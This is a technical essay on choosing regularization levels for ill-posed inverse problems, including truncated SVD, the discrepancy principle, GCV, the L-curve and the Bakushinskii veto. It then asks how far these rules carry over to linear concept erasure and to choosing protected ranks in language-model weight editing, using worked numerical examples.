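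In Jacques Hadamard's definition, a problem is *ill-posed* if some data have no solution, the solution is not unique, or it does not depend continuously on the data. Kirisits, Mejri and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Methods for Nonlinear Inverse Problems*, describe the lack of continuity as particularly challenging in practice. A finite linear system with an invertible matrix is well-posed by this definition, but solving it can still amplify tiny errors until the solution is useless. Austin, Español and Pasha (2022), in *The Image Deblurring Problem*, blurred a 64 × 64 pixel image and added about 0.1% noise, too little to notice easily. Solving Ax = b, where A is the blurring matrix and b is the noisy, blurred image, then gave an image unrelated to the original. The singular values of A spanned about thirteen orders of magnitude, with no large gap between them.

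How hard an inverse problem is depends on how fast its singular values fall. Jia and Yang (2017), in *Modified Truncated Randomized Singular Value Decomposition (MTRSVD) Algorithms*, give the usual classification. If the jth singular value falls as 1/j^a, the problem is mildly ill-posed when a is between ½ and 1, and moderately ill-posed when a is above 1. If each singular value is a fixed fraction of the one before, the problem is severely ill-posed.

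### Bias and variance

Singular value decomposition splits the problem into separate equations, one for each singular direction:

bᵢ = σᵢxᵢ + eᵢ.

Here σᵢ is the singular value, and bᵢ, xᵢ and eᵢ are the coefficients of the data, the unknown and the noise. Dividing bᵢ by σᵢ gives xᵢ + eᵢ/σᵢ, so a singular value of 0.01 multiplies the noise by 100. In the rest of this section, the noise is assumed to be *white*, meaning that it is independent between measurements and has the same standard deviation δ in each. White noise also has standard deviation δ along every singular direction, because rotating the coordinates does not change its distribution.

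The following example has five directions and δ = 0.02.

| Direction | Singular value | True coefficient | Clean data | Noise in the recovered coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.0036 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.0006 | 2 |

Truncated SVD estimates the first k coefficients as bᵢ/σᵢ and sets the others to zero. Each coefficient it keeps has an error of eᵢ/σᵢ, whose mean square is δ²/σᵢ². Each coefficient it drops has an error of xᵢ. The expected squared error is therefore

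Σ_{i>k} xᵢ² + δ² Σ_{i≤k} 1/σᵢ².

The first sum is the squared *bias*, the signal lost by truncating. The second is the *variance*, the noise let in.

| Terms kept | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3305 | 0.0004 | 0.331 |
| 2 | 0.0805 | 0.0048 | 0.085 |
| 3 | 0.0180 | 0.0448 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.0036 | 0.4893 | 0.493 |
| 5 | 0 | 4.4893 | 4.489 |

Three terms are best. Stopping one term early raises the error by about a third, while stopping one term late multiplies it by nearly eight. In general, adding a term helps exactly when δ²/σᵢ² is less than xᵢ², that is, when the clean data coefficient σᵢ|xᵢ| is larger than the noise δ. The best number of terms therefore depends on x and δ as well as on the singular values.

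An analyst does not know x, so a practical rule has to use the noise level, the data, or both. *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (2025) calls a rule *a priori* if it uses only the noise level and *a posteriori* if it also uses the data. *Heuristic* rules use only the data. According to *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026), an optimal choice uses both the noise level and the data.

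An a priori rule needs an assumption about how smooth the solution is. Blanchard, Hoffmann and Reiß (2017), in *Early stopping for statistical inverse problems via truncated SVD estimation*, consider singular values that fall as 1/i^p and solutions for which Σ i^{2β}xᵢ² is at most R². The bounds on squared bias and variance then balance when k is of the order of

(R/δ)^{2/(2β + 2p + 1)}.

With p = β = 1, reducing the noise tenfold justifies keeping about 2.5 times as many terms. If the analyst assumes the wrong β, the rule truncates at the wrong level and has no mechanism for correcting the error.

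### Comparing the data with the noise

The *discrete Picard condition* holds when the clean data coefficients fall faster than the singular values. Hansen explains in *The L-curve and its use in the numerical treatment of inverse problems* that this keeps the exact solution from being very large, since each of its coefficients is a clean data coefficient divided by a singular value. In the example, these ratios fall from 1 to 0.06, so the condition holds. White noise violates it because its coefficients have the same typical size in every direction.

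The analyst can use this difference to choose k by plotting |bᵢ| and keeping the terms before the plot flattens at the noise level. In the example, the root-mean-square values of the data coefficients are 1.000, 0.151, 0.032, 0.020 and 0.020, so the analyst keeps three terms. This method requires either a known noise level or enough noise-dominated coefficients to make the plateau visible.

The comparison is less reliable with actual noise than with averages. The third data coefficient exceeds 0.02 in only about 61% of random draws, and the fourth exceeds it in about 32%, nearly always because of noise. Raising the threshold to 0.04 almost always excludes the fourth term, but it also excludes the third in about 77% of draws. Analysts usually look at the trend over many neighbouring coefficients, but five directions are too few for that.

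### The discrepancy principle

V. A. Morozov's *discrepancy principle* is to stop fitting once the remaining misfit is no larger than the noise. If xₖ is the truncated solution and m is the number of measurements, the rule takes the smallest k for which

‖Axₖ − b‖ ≤ τδ√m,

where τ is a safety factor equal to or slightly above 1. The vector b − Axₖ is the *residual*. Its expected squared length, along with two other scores discussed below, is as follows in the example.

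| Terms kept | Squared residual | Predicted-data error | Cross-validation score | Length of solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02474 | 0.02354 | 0.001546 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.00184 | 0.00144 | 0.000204 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 0.00081 | 0.00121 | 0.000203 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 0.00040 | 0.00160 | 0.000400 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.00200 | undefined | 2.41 |

With τ = 1, the threshold for the squared residual is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002, so the rule stops at two terms, one too few. In random draws, it stops at two about 64% of the time.

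The threshold is too high because every fitted term also fits some of the noise. After k terms, only m − k noise coefficients remain in the residual. Renaut, Horst and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Regularization Parameters via Downsampling and the Singular Value Expansion*, describe using all m as a standard heuristic. Hansen, Jørgensen and Rasmussen (2021), in *Stopping Rules for Algebraic Iterative Reconstruction Methods in Computed Tomography*, replace √m with √(m − k), or with a corresponding quantity for methods that do not truncate. In the example, the corrected threshold for the squared residual after three terms is 0.0008 with τ = 1, just below the actual value of 0.00081. Raising the safety factor τ to 1.02 increases the threshold to 0.00083, so the rule stops at three terms.

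Hansen and colleagues tested both versions of the rule on simulated X-ray scans, using a method that improves the image step by step. Early steps mainly recover directions with large singular values, so the number of steps plays the role of k. The uncorrected rule stopped the method much too early, while the corrected one stopped it close to the best step.

Both versions depend on a good noise estimate. If an analyst in the example estimated the noise at 0.01 instead of 0.02, the uncorrected threshold would fall to 0.0005 and the rule would keep four terms, with an expected squared error of 0.49. With an estimate of 0.04, the rule would still keep two terms, so overestimating the noise is much safer here.

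Noise also makes the residual less reliable when there are many measurements. The squared residual includes roughly m squared noise terms, and their sum varies by about δ²√(2m) from one draw to the next. For 10,000 measurements, that is 141δ², enough to hide 35 clean data coefficients that are each twice the noise level. Blanchard and colleagues prove that a rule that computes terms in order and uses only those terms and the residual cannot reliably match the best error if the best k is much smaller than √m. If the best k is at least of the order of √m, a simple residual rule can match the best error up to a constant factor.

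Blanchard and colleagues therefore suggest computing somewhat more than √m terms before checking the residual. If the rule stops immediately, the best k may be smaller, and the analyst uses a conventional method to choose among the computed terms. This still avoids computing most of the SVD. *Smoothed residual stopping for statistical inverse problems via truncated SVD estimation* (2019) instead gives less weight to residual coefficients with small singular values, because those coefficients are mostly noise.

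In the idealised case of infinitely many measurements, white noise has infinite norm, so the discrepancy principle has no usable threshold. *Regularization of statistical inverse problems and the Bakushinskiĭ veto* (Becker, 2010) gives this as the reason the principle does not carry over directly from bounded noise to white noise.

### Estimating the prediction error

Another approach is to estimate how far Axₖ lies from the clean data. *Unbiased predictive risk estimation* chooses the k that minimises

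‖Axₖ − b‖² + 2kδ² − mδ².

The residual shrinks with every added term, even one that fits only noise, and the 2kδ² penalty corrects for this. In expectation, the score equals the error in the predicted data and is lowest at three terms.

For truncated SVD, adding a term reduces the error in the predicted data exactly when it reduces the error in the solution, because both require σᵢ|xᵢ| to exceed δ. But the two errors can change by very different amounts. A fourth term raises the prediction error from 0.0012 to 0.0016 but raises the solution error almost eightfold. With random noise, the score is better for four terms than for three in about one draw in six, so a rule that comes close to minimising prediction error can still give a poor solution.

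*Generalized cross-validation* (GCV) removes the need to know δ. Ordinary cross-validation leaves out one measurement, solves for x from the others, predicts the missing value and repeats this for every measurement. The result depends on the coordinates in which the data are written. GCV replaces a separate correction for each measurement with their average, which removes that dependence. For truncated SVD, it minimises

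‖Axₖ − b‖² / (m − k)².

As the number of measurements grows, the expected prediction error at the level GCV chooses approaches the lowest possible. But the GCV score can be so flat near its minimum that the minimum is hard to locate, as *Perturbation-Based Regularization for Signal Estimation in Linear Discrete Ill-posed Problems* (2016) points out. In the example, GCV selects three terms, but its score for two is less than 0.5% higher.

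GCV also assumes that the noise is independent between measurements. If neighbouring measurements share an error, the noise in a left-out measurement is partly predictable from the others, so fitting that noise improves the GCV score. In the larger simulated scans of Hansen and colleagues, GCV worked well with 1% and 5% noise. With 0.25% noise it ran for too many steps, but this mattered little because the reconstruction error was nearly flat there.

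All these scores require solutions at several truncation levels, which can take a lot of computation for large problems. Renaut and colleagues reduce this computation by estimating the amount of regularization from a coarser sample of the data. They prove that the estimate also applies to the full problem as long as the coarse version is a consistent sampling of the same equation.

### The balancing principle

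O. V. Lepskii's *balancing principle* compares solutions with one another instead of with the data. It keeps the smallest k such that, for every larger j,

‖xⱼ − xₖ‖ ≤ κδ(Σ_{i≤j} 1/σᵢ²)^{1/2}.

The right-hand side is a constant κ times the typical size of the noise in xⱼ. If a longer solution differs from xₖ by no more than this, the difference could be noise, so it is not evidence that the extra terms contain signal. The rule needs the noise level and the solutions for larger k, but no assumption about how smooth the true solution is.

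In the example, κ largely determines the result. With root-mean-square differences, any κ from 1 to 1.5 gives three terms, and any κ from about 1.6 to 7.2 gives two. *Nonlinear Tikhonov regularization in Hilbert scales with oversmoothing penalty* (2020) also found in numerical tests that the principle's success depends heavily on this constant.

Theory does not give a universal value for κ. *A Probabilistic Oracle Inequality and Quantification of Uncertainty* (2022) presents a counterexample showing that κ must change with the noise level in severely ill-posed problems. For Gaussian noise, the usual κ grows logarithmically as the noise falls, which gives the best possible convergence rate up to a logarithmic factor.

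### Looking for white noise or a stable solution

Once a solution has captured all the recoverable signal, its residual should look like noise. Hansen and colleagues test this with a *normalized cumulative periodogram*. They take the Fourier transform of the residual, square the size of each coefficient and leave out the constant term. If the remaining powers are p₁, …, p_q, the share in the first j frequencies is

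cⱼ = (p₁ + … + pⱼ)/(p₁ + … + p_q).

White noise has equal expected power at every frequency, so cⱼ should be close to j/q. The rule chooses the step at which the cⱼ are closest to the straight line j/q. In a scan, the data come in separate projections, one per angle, so the rule measures the distance from the line for each projection and averages the distances.

In one simulated scan, the rule stopped after 179 steps. The best stopping point was 497, but the error barely changed between 150 and 700. In a larger scan with 1% noise, the rule stopped at 189 steps and the best was 157. The rule can be used without knowing δ, but the noise must be white or have correlations known well enough to remove. The rule's score can also rise and fall repeatedly, so taking the first minimum may mean stopping too early.

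The same idea applies to the singular coefficients in the example. After two terms, the expected squares left in the residual are 0.00103, 0.00041 and 0.00040, so the first is more than twice either of the others. After three terms, the two that remain are nearly equal. Two or three numbers would be too few for a real test to show much.

*Quasi-optimality* looks for the point at which the solution changes least. For truncated SVD, it minimises

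‖xₖ₊₁ − xₖ‖ = |bₖ₊₁|/σₖ₊₁.

The reasoning is that early steps are large because they add signal and late steps are large because they add noise, so the smallest step should lie near the best level. In the example, the root-mean-square steps are 1.00, 0.50, 0.32, 0.68 and 2.00, and the smallest is the step from two terms to three. The formula as written keeps two terms, while a version that keeps the later solution gives three.

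A small true coefficient can make this rule keep too few terms. If the second coefficient were 0 instead of 0.5, the smallest typical step would be from one term to two, so the rule would usually keep one term. The expected squared error would then be 0.081 with one term, compared with 0.063 with three.

### The L-curve and its critics

The *L-curve* plots the length of the solution against the length of the residual, both on logarithmic scales, as the amount of regularization varies. Heavy regularization gives a short solution and a large residual. Relaxing it reduces the residual at first, while the solution barely grows. Later, the solution fills with noise and grows quickly, with little further drop in the residual. Hansen explains the shape as a flat curve for clean data joined to a steep one for pure noise, and recommends the amount of regularization at the corner between them.

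The usual definition of the corner is the point of greatest curvature. If ρ and η are the logarithms of the residual length and the solution length, and primes are derivatives with respect to the regularization parameter, the curvature is

(ρ′η″ − ρ″η′) / (ρ′² + η′²)^{3/2}.

This requires a parameter that varies continuously, as in Tikhonov regularization, which shrinks small singular directions gradually instead of dropping them. Truncated SVD gives separate points, so the analyst has to look for the sharpest turn among them. In the example, that turn is at three terms but is only about 17 degrees. The point for five terms is missing from the plot because its residual is zero.

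In the mid-1990s, Martin Hanke and Curtis Vogel independently showed that the L-curve method can fail. Hanke constructed a problem in which the regularization it chooses vanishes too quickly as the noise falls, so the solutions do not converge to the true one. He found similar behaviour in finite problems when the true solution was smooth. Vogel showed that, with random noise, the solutions can also fail to converge as the number of measurements grows.

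The slope of the curve helps to explain both results. Adding a term lowers the squared residual by b² and raises the squared length of the solution by b²/σ², where b and σ are that term's data coefficient and singular value. On the logarithmic plot, the slope is therefore about

‖Axₖ − b‖² / (σ²‖xₖ‖²).

The curve becomes steep once the singular value σ falls to about the ratio of the residual length to the solution length. If the solution is smooth, the residual near the corner is almost all noise, so the singular value at the corner shrinks in proportion to the noise. Noise of length ε along the last kept direction adds an error of length ε/σ to the solution. Hanke's problem is that this error does not go away when ε and σ shrink together.

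In Vogel's setting, repeatedly sampling the same underlying signal makes both the singular values and the residual grow with the square root of the number of measurements, so the corner of the L-curve stays at about the same number of terms. But the best number of terms keeps rising, because more measurements reveal weaker coefficients. The L-curve method therefore oversmooths more as measurements are added.

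Defenders of the L-curve can answer that an analyst has one data set, with a fixed size and noise level. Hansen and O'Leary (1993), in *The Use of the L-Curve in the Regularization of Discrete Ill-Posed Problems*, had already limited their analysis to problems of fixed size and set convergence aside. Hansen also cites successful uses in geoscience and tomography. This is a fair defence of the L-curve as a practical tool, but it doesn't show how to tell in advance whether the L-curve will work badly on a particular problem.

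A later response was to change the rule. Kindermann and Raik (2019), in *A simplified L-curve method as error estimator*, showed that only one factor in the curvature formula for Tikhonov regularization can become large. They kept that factor and dropped the rest. One of their two versions minimises

(−½ α dL/dα)^{1/2},

where α is the regularization parameter and L is the squared length of the solution. It therefore looks for the point at which the solution's length is most stable, much as quasi-optimality looks for the point at which the solution itself is.

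They proved that this version converges if the noise is not too smooth. For very smooth solutions, it converges more slowly than the best possible rule. The proof does not cover the original L-curve, which they say does not seem possible to analyze in this way.

### The Bakushinskii veto

The restriction on the noise is necessary. In 1984, A. B. Bakushinskii proved that if a problem is ill-posed, no rule that ignores the noise level can converge to the true solution for every possible noise vector as the noise goes to zero. This result, known as the *Bakushinskii veto*, applies to GCV, the L-curve and quasi-optimality.

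To prove this, suppose a rule uses only the data and always converges. Exact data are a special case of noisy data, so the rule must recover the exact solution from them. Now take a sequence of exact data sets, each with a different solution, that approaches another exact data set b. The rule recovers each solution exactly. But these data sets are also noisy versions of b with less and less noise, so the recovered solutions must approach the solution for b. Small changes in the data therefore cause only small changes in the solution, so the problem is not ill-posed.

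The example shows the ambiguity behind the proof. Suppose the fourth data coefficient is 0.0236. A true coefficient of 0.12 with noise of 0.02 in the data would produce this value, and so would a true coefficient of 0.787 with no noise. The analyst should drop the term in the first case and keep it in the second, but a rule that uses only the data has to make the same choice in both.

The veto does not formally apply to a problem with finitely many directions, because the error goes to zero with the noise even if all five terms in the example are kept. *Regularization of Inverse Problems* (2020) notes that heuristic rules for finite problems necessarily depend on the dimension. This guarantee of convergence may also be too weak to help. The smallest singular value in the example is 0.01, so the error of the full solution can be as much as 100 times the noise.

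Heuristic rules often work because random noise rarely resembles clean data. The worst case in the veto is noise that could have come from a plausible solution, with coefficients that fall as fast as those of clean data. The coefficients of white noise instead level off, and this plateau is visible in the data. Kindermann and Raik's convergence theory formalizes this by requiring the noise to have enough of its squared length in directions with small singular values. White noise in the example meets this requirement at a cut-off between the third and fourth terms, but noise lying entirely along the first direction would not.

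Becker proved that the veto does not extend to random noise in general. Whether a similar result holds depends on which probability distributions the noise is allowed to follow. A method can also converge by using extra information other than the noise level. Becker cites one by V. K. Ivanov that uses an upper bound on the length of the solution.

Repeated measurements can provide an estimate of the noise level. *Beyond the Bakushinskii veto* (2018) averages the repeats and estimates the remaining noise from their spread. As the number of repeats grows, this method converges with high probability at the best rate possible for a known noise level, even if the noise distribution is unknown. In the example, ten repeats would determine δ to within about 10% and reduce the noise in the average to 0.0063. Keeping three terms would still be best, and the expected squared error would fall from 0.063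 to 0.022.

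## Whether the inverse-problem rules carry over

The rules for truncating an inverse problem carry over well to estimating a probe's weights, and one of them, the discrepancy principle, also carries over to choosing a removal rank. The rules mostly fail for choosing a protected rank, because a weight edit has no measurement noise.

The inverse-problem rules assume that the analyst is inverting a known linear operator, that the data are noisy, that small singular values amplify the noise, that the error falls and then rises as the analyst keeps more terms, and that a single loss measures that error. No study appears to have tested the rules directly on concept erasure or weight editing, so the comparison has to rely on derivations and worked examples.

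The closest published idea is in a LessWrong post, *a conceptor by any other name*, which describes the strength of a gradual filter on activation directions as a "noise level" and assumes equal noise in every direction. The post suggests three ways to choose the strength, none of which measures the noise: trying several values, aiming for a chosen share of the dimensions, or using a criterion from Herbert Jaeger, who introduced these filters.

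### Probe weights as an inverse problem

Let x be an activation and z a label, both with their means subtracted. Let Σ be the activation covariance and s the cross-covariance. The weights w of the best linear predictor of z satisfy

Σw = s.

*Kernel Partial Least Squares is Universally Consistent* (2009) describes regression this way, with the covariance of the inputs on the left side of the equation and their covariance with the response on the right. INLP deletes the direction w itself if its classifier is a linear regression, while LEACE subtracts (bᵀx)s from each activation x, where b is w rescaled so that bᵀs = 1.

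The analyst has to estimate s by averaging xz over n samples. The noise in this average is easiest to see after whitening. Let y = Σ^{−1/2}x, which has variance 1 in every direction and no correlations between directions. Multiplying both sides of the equation by Σ^{−1/2} gives

Σ^{1/2}w = Σ^{−1/2}s.

This has the standard form Ax = b. The singular values of the operator Σ^{1/2} are √v₁, √v₂ and so on, where vⱼ is the variance along the jth eigenvector. The right-hand side is the mean of yz. If the label is unrelated to the activations, the covariance between the sampling errors in directions j and k is

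E[yⱼyₖz²]/n = E[yⱼyₖ] E[z²]/n.

This equals σ_z²/n when j = k and zero otherwise, where σ_z is the label's standard deviation. The noise is therefore white, with standard deviation σ_z/√n in every direction. For a balanced label coded as +1 and −1, z² is always 1, so the noise is almost white even if the label is related to the activations. The noise is smaller only in the concept direction, by a factor of √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the label and its best linear prediction.

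The Picard plot and the discrepancy principle need a noise level, which this formula gives from the sample size alone. For example, the noise level is 0.01 for 10,000 inputs with a balanced label. Suppose the activations have five directions with the following properties.

| Direction | Variance | Correlation with label | Noise in correlation | True weight | Noise in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
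| 1 | 100 | 0.300 | 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.100 | 0.01 | 0.032 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.040 | 0.01 | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.100 |

On a Picard plot, the root-mean-square estimated correlations would be 0.300, 0.100, 0.041, 0.013 and 0.010. They level off after the third, which supports keeping three terms. The discrepancy principle also keeps three, because the expected squared residual first falls below the threshold of 5 × 0.0001 = 0.0005 after the third term, when it drops from 0.0020 to 0.0003.

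Three terms are in fact best, but how much this matters depends on the purpose of the probe.

| Terms kept | Squared error in the weights | Squared error in the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0036 | 0.0118 |
| 2 | 0.0027 | 0.0019 |
| 3 | 0.0012 | 0.0004 |
| 4 | 0.0015 | 0.0004 |
| 5 | 0.0111 | 0.0005 |

Keeping all five terms instead of three makes the error in the weights almost ten times as large, but the error in the predictions only about 1.4 times as large. To make a prediction, the probe multiplies each weight by an activation coordinate of typical size √vⱼ, which cancels the amplification. Blanchard and colleagues call the prediction error the "weak" norm for this reason. The premise about small singular values therefore holds for the weights but not for predictions on similar inputs. The amplification matters again if new inputs vary more than the sample did along the low-variance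 directions.

Whitening also affects where the discrepancy principle stops. In the original, unwhitened equation Σw = s, the noise along direction j has standard deviation σ_z√(vⱼ/n), so the high-variance directions dominate the threshold. In the example, the threshold rises to 0.0111. The squared residual after two terms is 0.0017, so the rule stops one term early, which more than doubles the error in the weights.

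### Support from regression theory

In *Analyzing the discrepancy principle for kernelized spectral filter learning algorithms*, Celisse and Wahl (2020) extended the discrepancy principle from inverse problems to regression, which learns a function from random samples. They assume the analyst knows the noise variance. The ordinary rule achieves the best possible convergence rate when the function is too irregular for the model class to represent exactly. For smoother functions, they use versions of the rule that first smooth the residual. Their proofs require a filter that changes continuously, so the results cover Tikhonov regularization and gradient descent but not the hard cut-off of truncated SVD.

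*Beyond the Bakushinskii veto* covers the hard cut-off. Its setting is averaged measurements, and the estimated cross-covariance fits because it is an average in which each yz is one measurement. For a balanced label, 4,096 dimensions and 10,000 samples, the paper's estimate of the total length of the noise is √(4,096/10,000) = 0.64, the same as the correlation that a random label produces. The paper also suggests rescaling the equation with the covariance of the measurements, which is what whitening does here.

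The convergence guarantee is only probabilistic, because in rare samples the noise estimate can be much too low and the rule can keep far too many terms. The paper gives an example where these rare failures prevent the average squared error from converging. It also considers an "emergency stop", which limits how weak the regularization may become.

The second paper assumes the operator is known exactly, whereas an analyst doing erasure has to estimate Σ as well as s. *Nonparametric approximation of conditional expectation operators* (2020) lists this as a feature of regression when it is treated as an inverse problem. If the analyst treats the sampled activations as fixed and whitens them with their own covariance, the noise is still equal in every direction, provided the unpredictable part of the label has constant variance. The noise's standard deviation is then that of the unpredictable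 part, divided by √n. If the activations explain 90% of the label's variance, using σ_z/√n instead overestimates the noise by a factor of about three, so the analyst truncates too early, which is usually safer than truncating too late.

The small eigenvalues of the estimated covariance are a more serious problem. They determine how much the noise is amplified, and they are often much too small when n is not far above d.

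### When the noise is not flat

An unbalanced label can make the noise uneven across directions. Suppose a concept is present in 5% of inputs, and those inputs have a mean square of 4 along one whitened direction, compared with 1 over all inputs. The noise in that direction is then about twice σ_z/√n, because the estimate depends heavily on those few inputs and their coordinates are large.

Correlated tokens can have a much larger effect. Suppose a sample has 16 documents of 1,024 tokens each, and the label is the document's language. For a direction whose value is constant within each document, the noise level is 1/√16 = 0.25. For a direction whose value varies independently from token to token, it is 1/√16,384, or about 0.008. A Picard plot with a single noise line at 0.008 would make the first direction look highly significant even if it were unrelated to language. Shuffling labels by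 document gives a separate noise level for each direction.

The plot can also be difficult to read because random variation in the coefficients often hides where they level off. *Estimation of the Regularization Parameter in Linear Discrete Ill-Posed Problems* (2016) points this out and averages neighbouring squared coefficients so that a program can find this point automatically. *Convergence of Regularization Parameters for Solutions* (2018) notes that the number of usable coefficients is generally smaller than the numerical rank, which is the number of singular values a computer can distinguish from zero. A full-rank activation covariance therefore doesn't justify using every direction.

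### Whether the concept follows the spectrum

Truncating by variance works only if the concept's signal is mostly in the high-variance directions. In many inverse problems, physical laws give some reason to expect this. Blurring a photograph, for instance, weakens fine detail much more than broad shapes. The covariance of activations gives no similar reason to expect it for a concept. In Kiepura and colleagues' document embeddings, the two leading eigenvectors held nearly all of the concept's linear signal in one corpus but only about a quarter in another.

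Suppose a concept has a true correlation of 0.3 with 4,096-dimensional activations, spread evenly over the whitened directions. Each direction then has a correlation of 0.0047, less than half the noise level of 0.01 for 10,000 samples. The Picard plot is flat at about 0.011, and the best truncation for prediction keeps no terms. But the total squared residual is 0.50, compared with 0.41 for pure noise, so the discrepancy principle correctly detects the concept but keeps about 740 terms, which is a poor truncation for prediction.

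The opposite problem occurs if the best number of terms is small. Blanchard and colleagues put the lower limit for residual-based rules at about the square root of the dimension, which is 64 here. If the concept needs only five terms, random variation in the other 4,091 can hide whether the fifth belongs. Kirisits and colleagues note more generally that an inverse problem has no quantitative error bound without prior information about the solution. For a concept, that information would have to include how its signal is spread over the spectrum.

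### What truncation changes in LEACE

Truncating the probe weights in LEACE does not change how well it hides the concept from a retrained linear probe. If the analyst truncates b and rescales it so that bᵀs is still 1, the map still sends the estimated s to zero, so it deletes the same direction as before. Holstege and colleagues proved that the deleted directions alone determine what a linear model can recover when refit without regularization. Truncating b affects only how the map changes the rest of the activation. In the five-direction example with the true covariances, keeping three terms in b increases the mean squared change by less than 0.1%.

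To hide the concept better on new inputs, the analyst has to estimate s more accurately. After whitening, this means removing noise from a vector, with no operator left to invert. The inverse-problem rules still apply, because many of them originated in this simpler setting, as *A Probabilistic Oracle Inequality and Quantification of Uncertainty* explains.

When a concept has a true correlation of 0.3 and the analyst estimates s from 10,000 samples in 4,096 dimensions, deleting the untruncated estimate leaves a correlation of 0.27. If the whole concept lies in the first 100 eigenvectors, keeping only those coefficients reduces the squared noise from 0.41 to 0.01, and deleting the truncated estimate leaves a correlation of about 0.09. If the concept is spread evenly across all the eigenvectors, the same truncation discards nearly all of its signal, and deleting the resulting estimate leaves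 a correlation of 0.30. Deleting a truncated estimate no longer guarantees linear guardedness on the fitting sample, so truncation helps only on new inputs.

### The removal rank as a test for leftover association

Choosing how many concept directions to delete meets fewer of these rules' premises. The cross-covariance is noisy, but the analyst does not divide by small singular values, so nothing amplifies the noise. In truncated SVD, useful terms reduce the error, but an unnecessary term can make that same error many times larger. In erasure, the residual concept information falls and then stays flat as the analyst deletes more directions, while unnecessary deletions add some collateral damage. To get a minimum, the analyst has to combine residual information and collateral damage into one loss and decide how much weight to give each.

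The discrepancy principle can still identify the point at which the remaining association looks like noise. Suppose the activations have p coordinates, the label has q independent coordinates, and there are n samples. After removing r real directions, noise alone leaves a sum of squared canonical correlations of about

(p − r)(q − r)/n.

The analyst removes the strongest directions until the sum of the remaining squared canonical correlations falls to about the level expected from noise, allowing for random variation. For six classes, 768 activation coordinates and 50,000 independent samples, suppose the squared canonical correlations are 0.50, 0.20, 0.05, 0.016 and 0.015. After removing two directions, the remaining sum is 0.081, and the sum expected from noise is 0.046. After removing three, the remaining sum is 0.031, and the expected sum is 0.0306. The standard deviation of this sum is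 about 0.001, so the analyst stops at three. This rule is similar to Bartlett's test. If the samples are not independent, the analyst can estimate the noise level by shuffling the labels instead of using the formula.

LEACE overfits by the standards of the discrepancy principle. In this example, it removes all five directions and leaves no association in the fitting sample, although chance alone would produce some. Deleting the two extra directions loses little, about 0.3% of the coordinates. The loss becomes serious when the label has many coordinates, as in Tello Ayala and colleagues' synthetic-image experiment, where LEACE deleted nearly the whole representation.

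INLP's rule of stopping once no new classifier beats the majority guess is the closest existing equivalent to these rules, but it ignores sampling error. In Ravfogel and colleagues' word-vector experiment, the held-out set would have contained about 4,500 male-associated and female-associated words, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 0.75 points. Both the final accuracy of 49.3% and a hypothetical 50.7% would therefore be indistinguishable from chance.

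The stopping rule cannot correct for a poor choice of directions. The single projection in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* guarded against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. Ravfogel and colleagues compare INLP to partial least squares, a regression method that chooses directions by their covariance with the label. For a single label, the first direction it chooses is s. If INLP removed s instead of the direction of the classifier's weights, the same stopping rule would end it after one round.

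Saillenfest and Lemberger recommend a similar rule for their nonlinear eraser. The user sets a limit on a measure of erasure, such as a probe's validation accuracy, and keeps as many directions as possible without exceeding it. This is the discrepancy principle with a user-chosen limit. A limit set at the score expected by chance corresponds to a noise level. A higher limit allows some concept information to remain. They also suggest plotting erasure and usefulness against rank and looking for a plateau or a local optimum.

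### The protected rank reverses the order

Truncated SVD keeps the directions with large singular values and discards the rest. A projection-based editor does the opposite by blocking changes along the high-variance directions and allowing them along the low-variance ones.

Even without a hard projection, an editor that penalises leakage favours low-variance directions. *ManiEdit* (2026) derives this for a single new key k. The update's size along the ith eigenvector is proportional to kᵢ/vᵢ, where kᵢ is the key's component along that eigenvector and vᵢ is the corresponding eigenvalue. In the two-dimensional example, the key (3, −1) has 80% of its squared length along the low-variance diagonal. Dividing each component by its eigenvalue raises that share to 98.5% in the update.

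In an inverse problem, dividing by a small number is dangerous because it amplifies noise in the numerator. In model editing, the numerator contains a key that is known exactly, so a large update in a low-variance direction is useful. It writes the new fact with little effect on existing knowledge.

The editor computes the required change in output by gradient descent, so the change is not a noisy measurement either, and reproducing it exactly is not overfitting. It can still be wrong in other ways. *DOW-KE* (2026) points out that when an editor spreads a change over several layers, each layer's formula fits only its local target and does not guarantee reaching the final one. This error is systematic, and an editor cannot correct it by fitting the local target less closely.

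The matrix of preserved keys does contain sampling noise, because the editor estimates it from a sample of text. This is noise in the operator, which most of the rules assume is exact. A recent exception is *A Structured-Surrogate Double-Model Approach to Regularization Parameter Selection* (2026), which compares solutions from two slightly different versions of the operator. With too little regularization, the solutions disagree because they depend on noise and details of each version. An editor could estimate the preserved matrix from two samples of text and compare the resulting updates. This would reveal an unstable cut-off, but with enough text the updates would agree at every cut-off, so the comparison could not select the best one.

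### When an edit has an error minimum

As the protected rank increases, leakage can fall and then rise, but only for some kinds of editor. Suppose the preserved keys have mean squares of 100, 10, 1 and 0.1 along four eigenvectors. The new key has squared components of 4, 4, 1.9 and 0.1 along them, and the edit has to raise the output by 1. The table compares three editors. The first makes the smallest weight change that fully achieves the edit. The second also fully achieves it, with the least possible leakage. The third uses AlphaEdit's formula with a size penalty of 10, the value Liu and colleagues use in BetaEdit.

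| Directions protected | Leakage, smallest change | Leakage, least possible | Leakage, size penalty | Edit achieved with size penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.42 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.16 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 38% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 17% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0001 | 1% |

The first editor works best with two protected directions. Protecting the first two removes the most damaging parts of the update, but also protecting the third leaves so little of the key that the update has to become very large.

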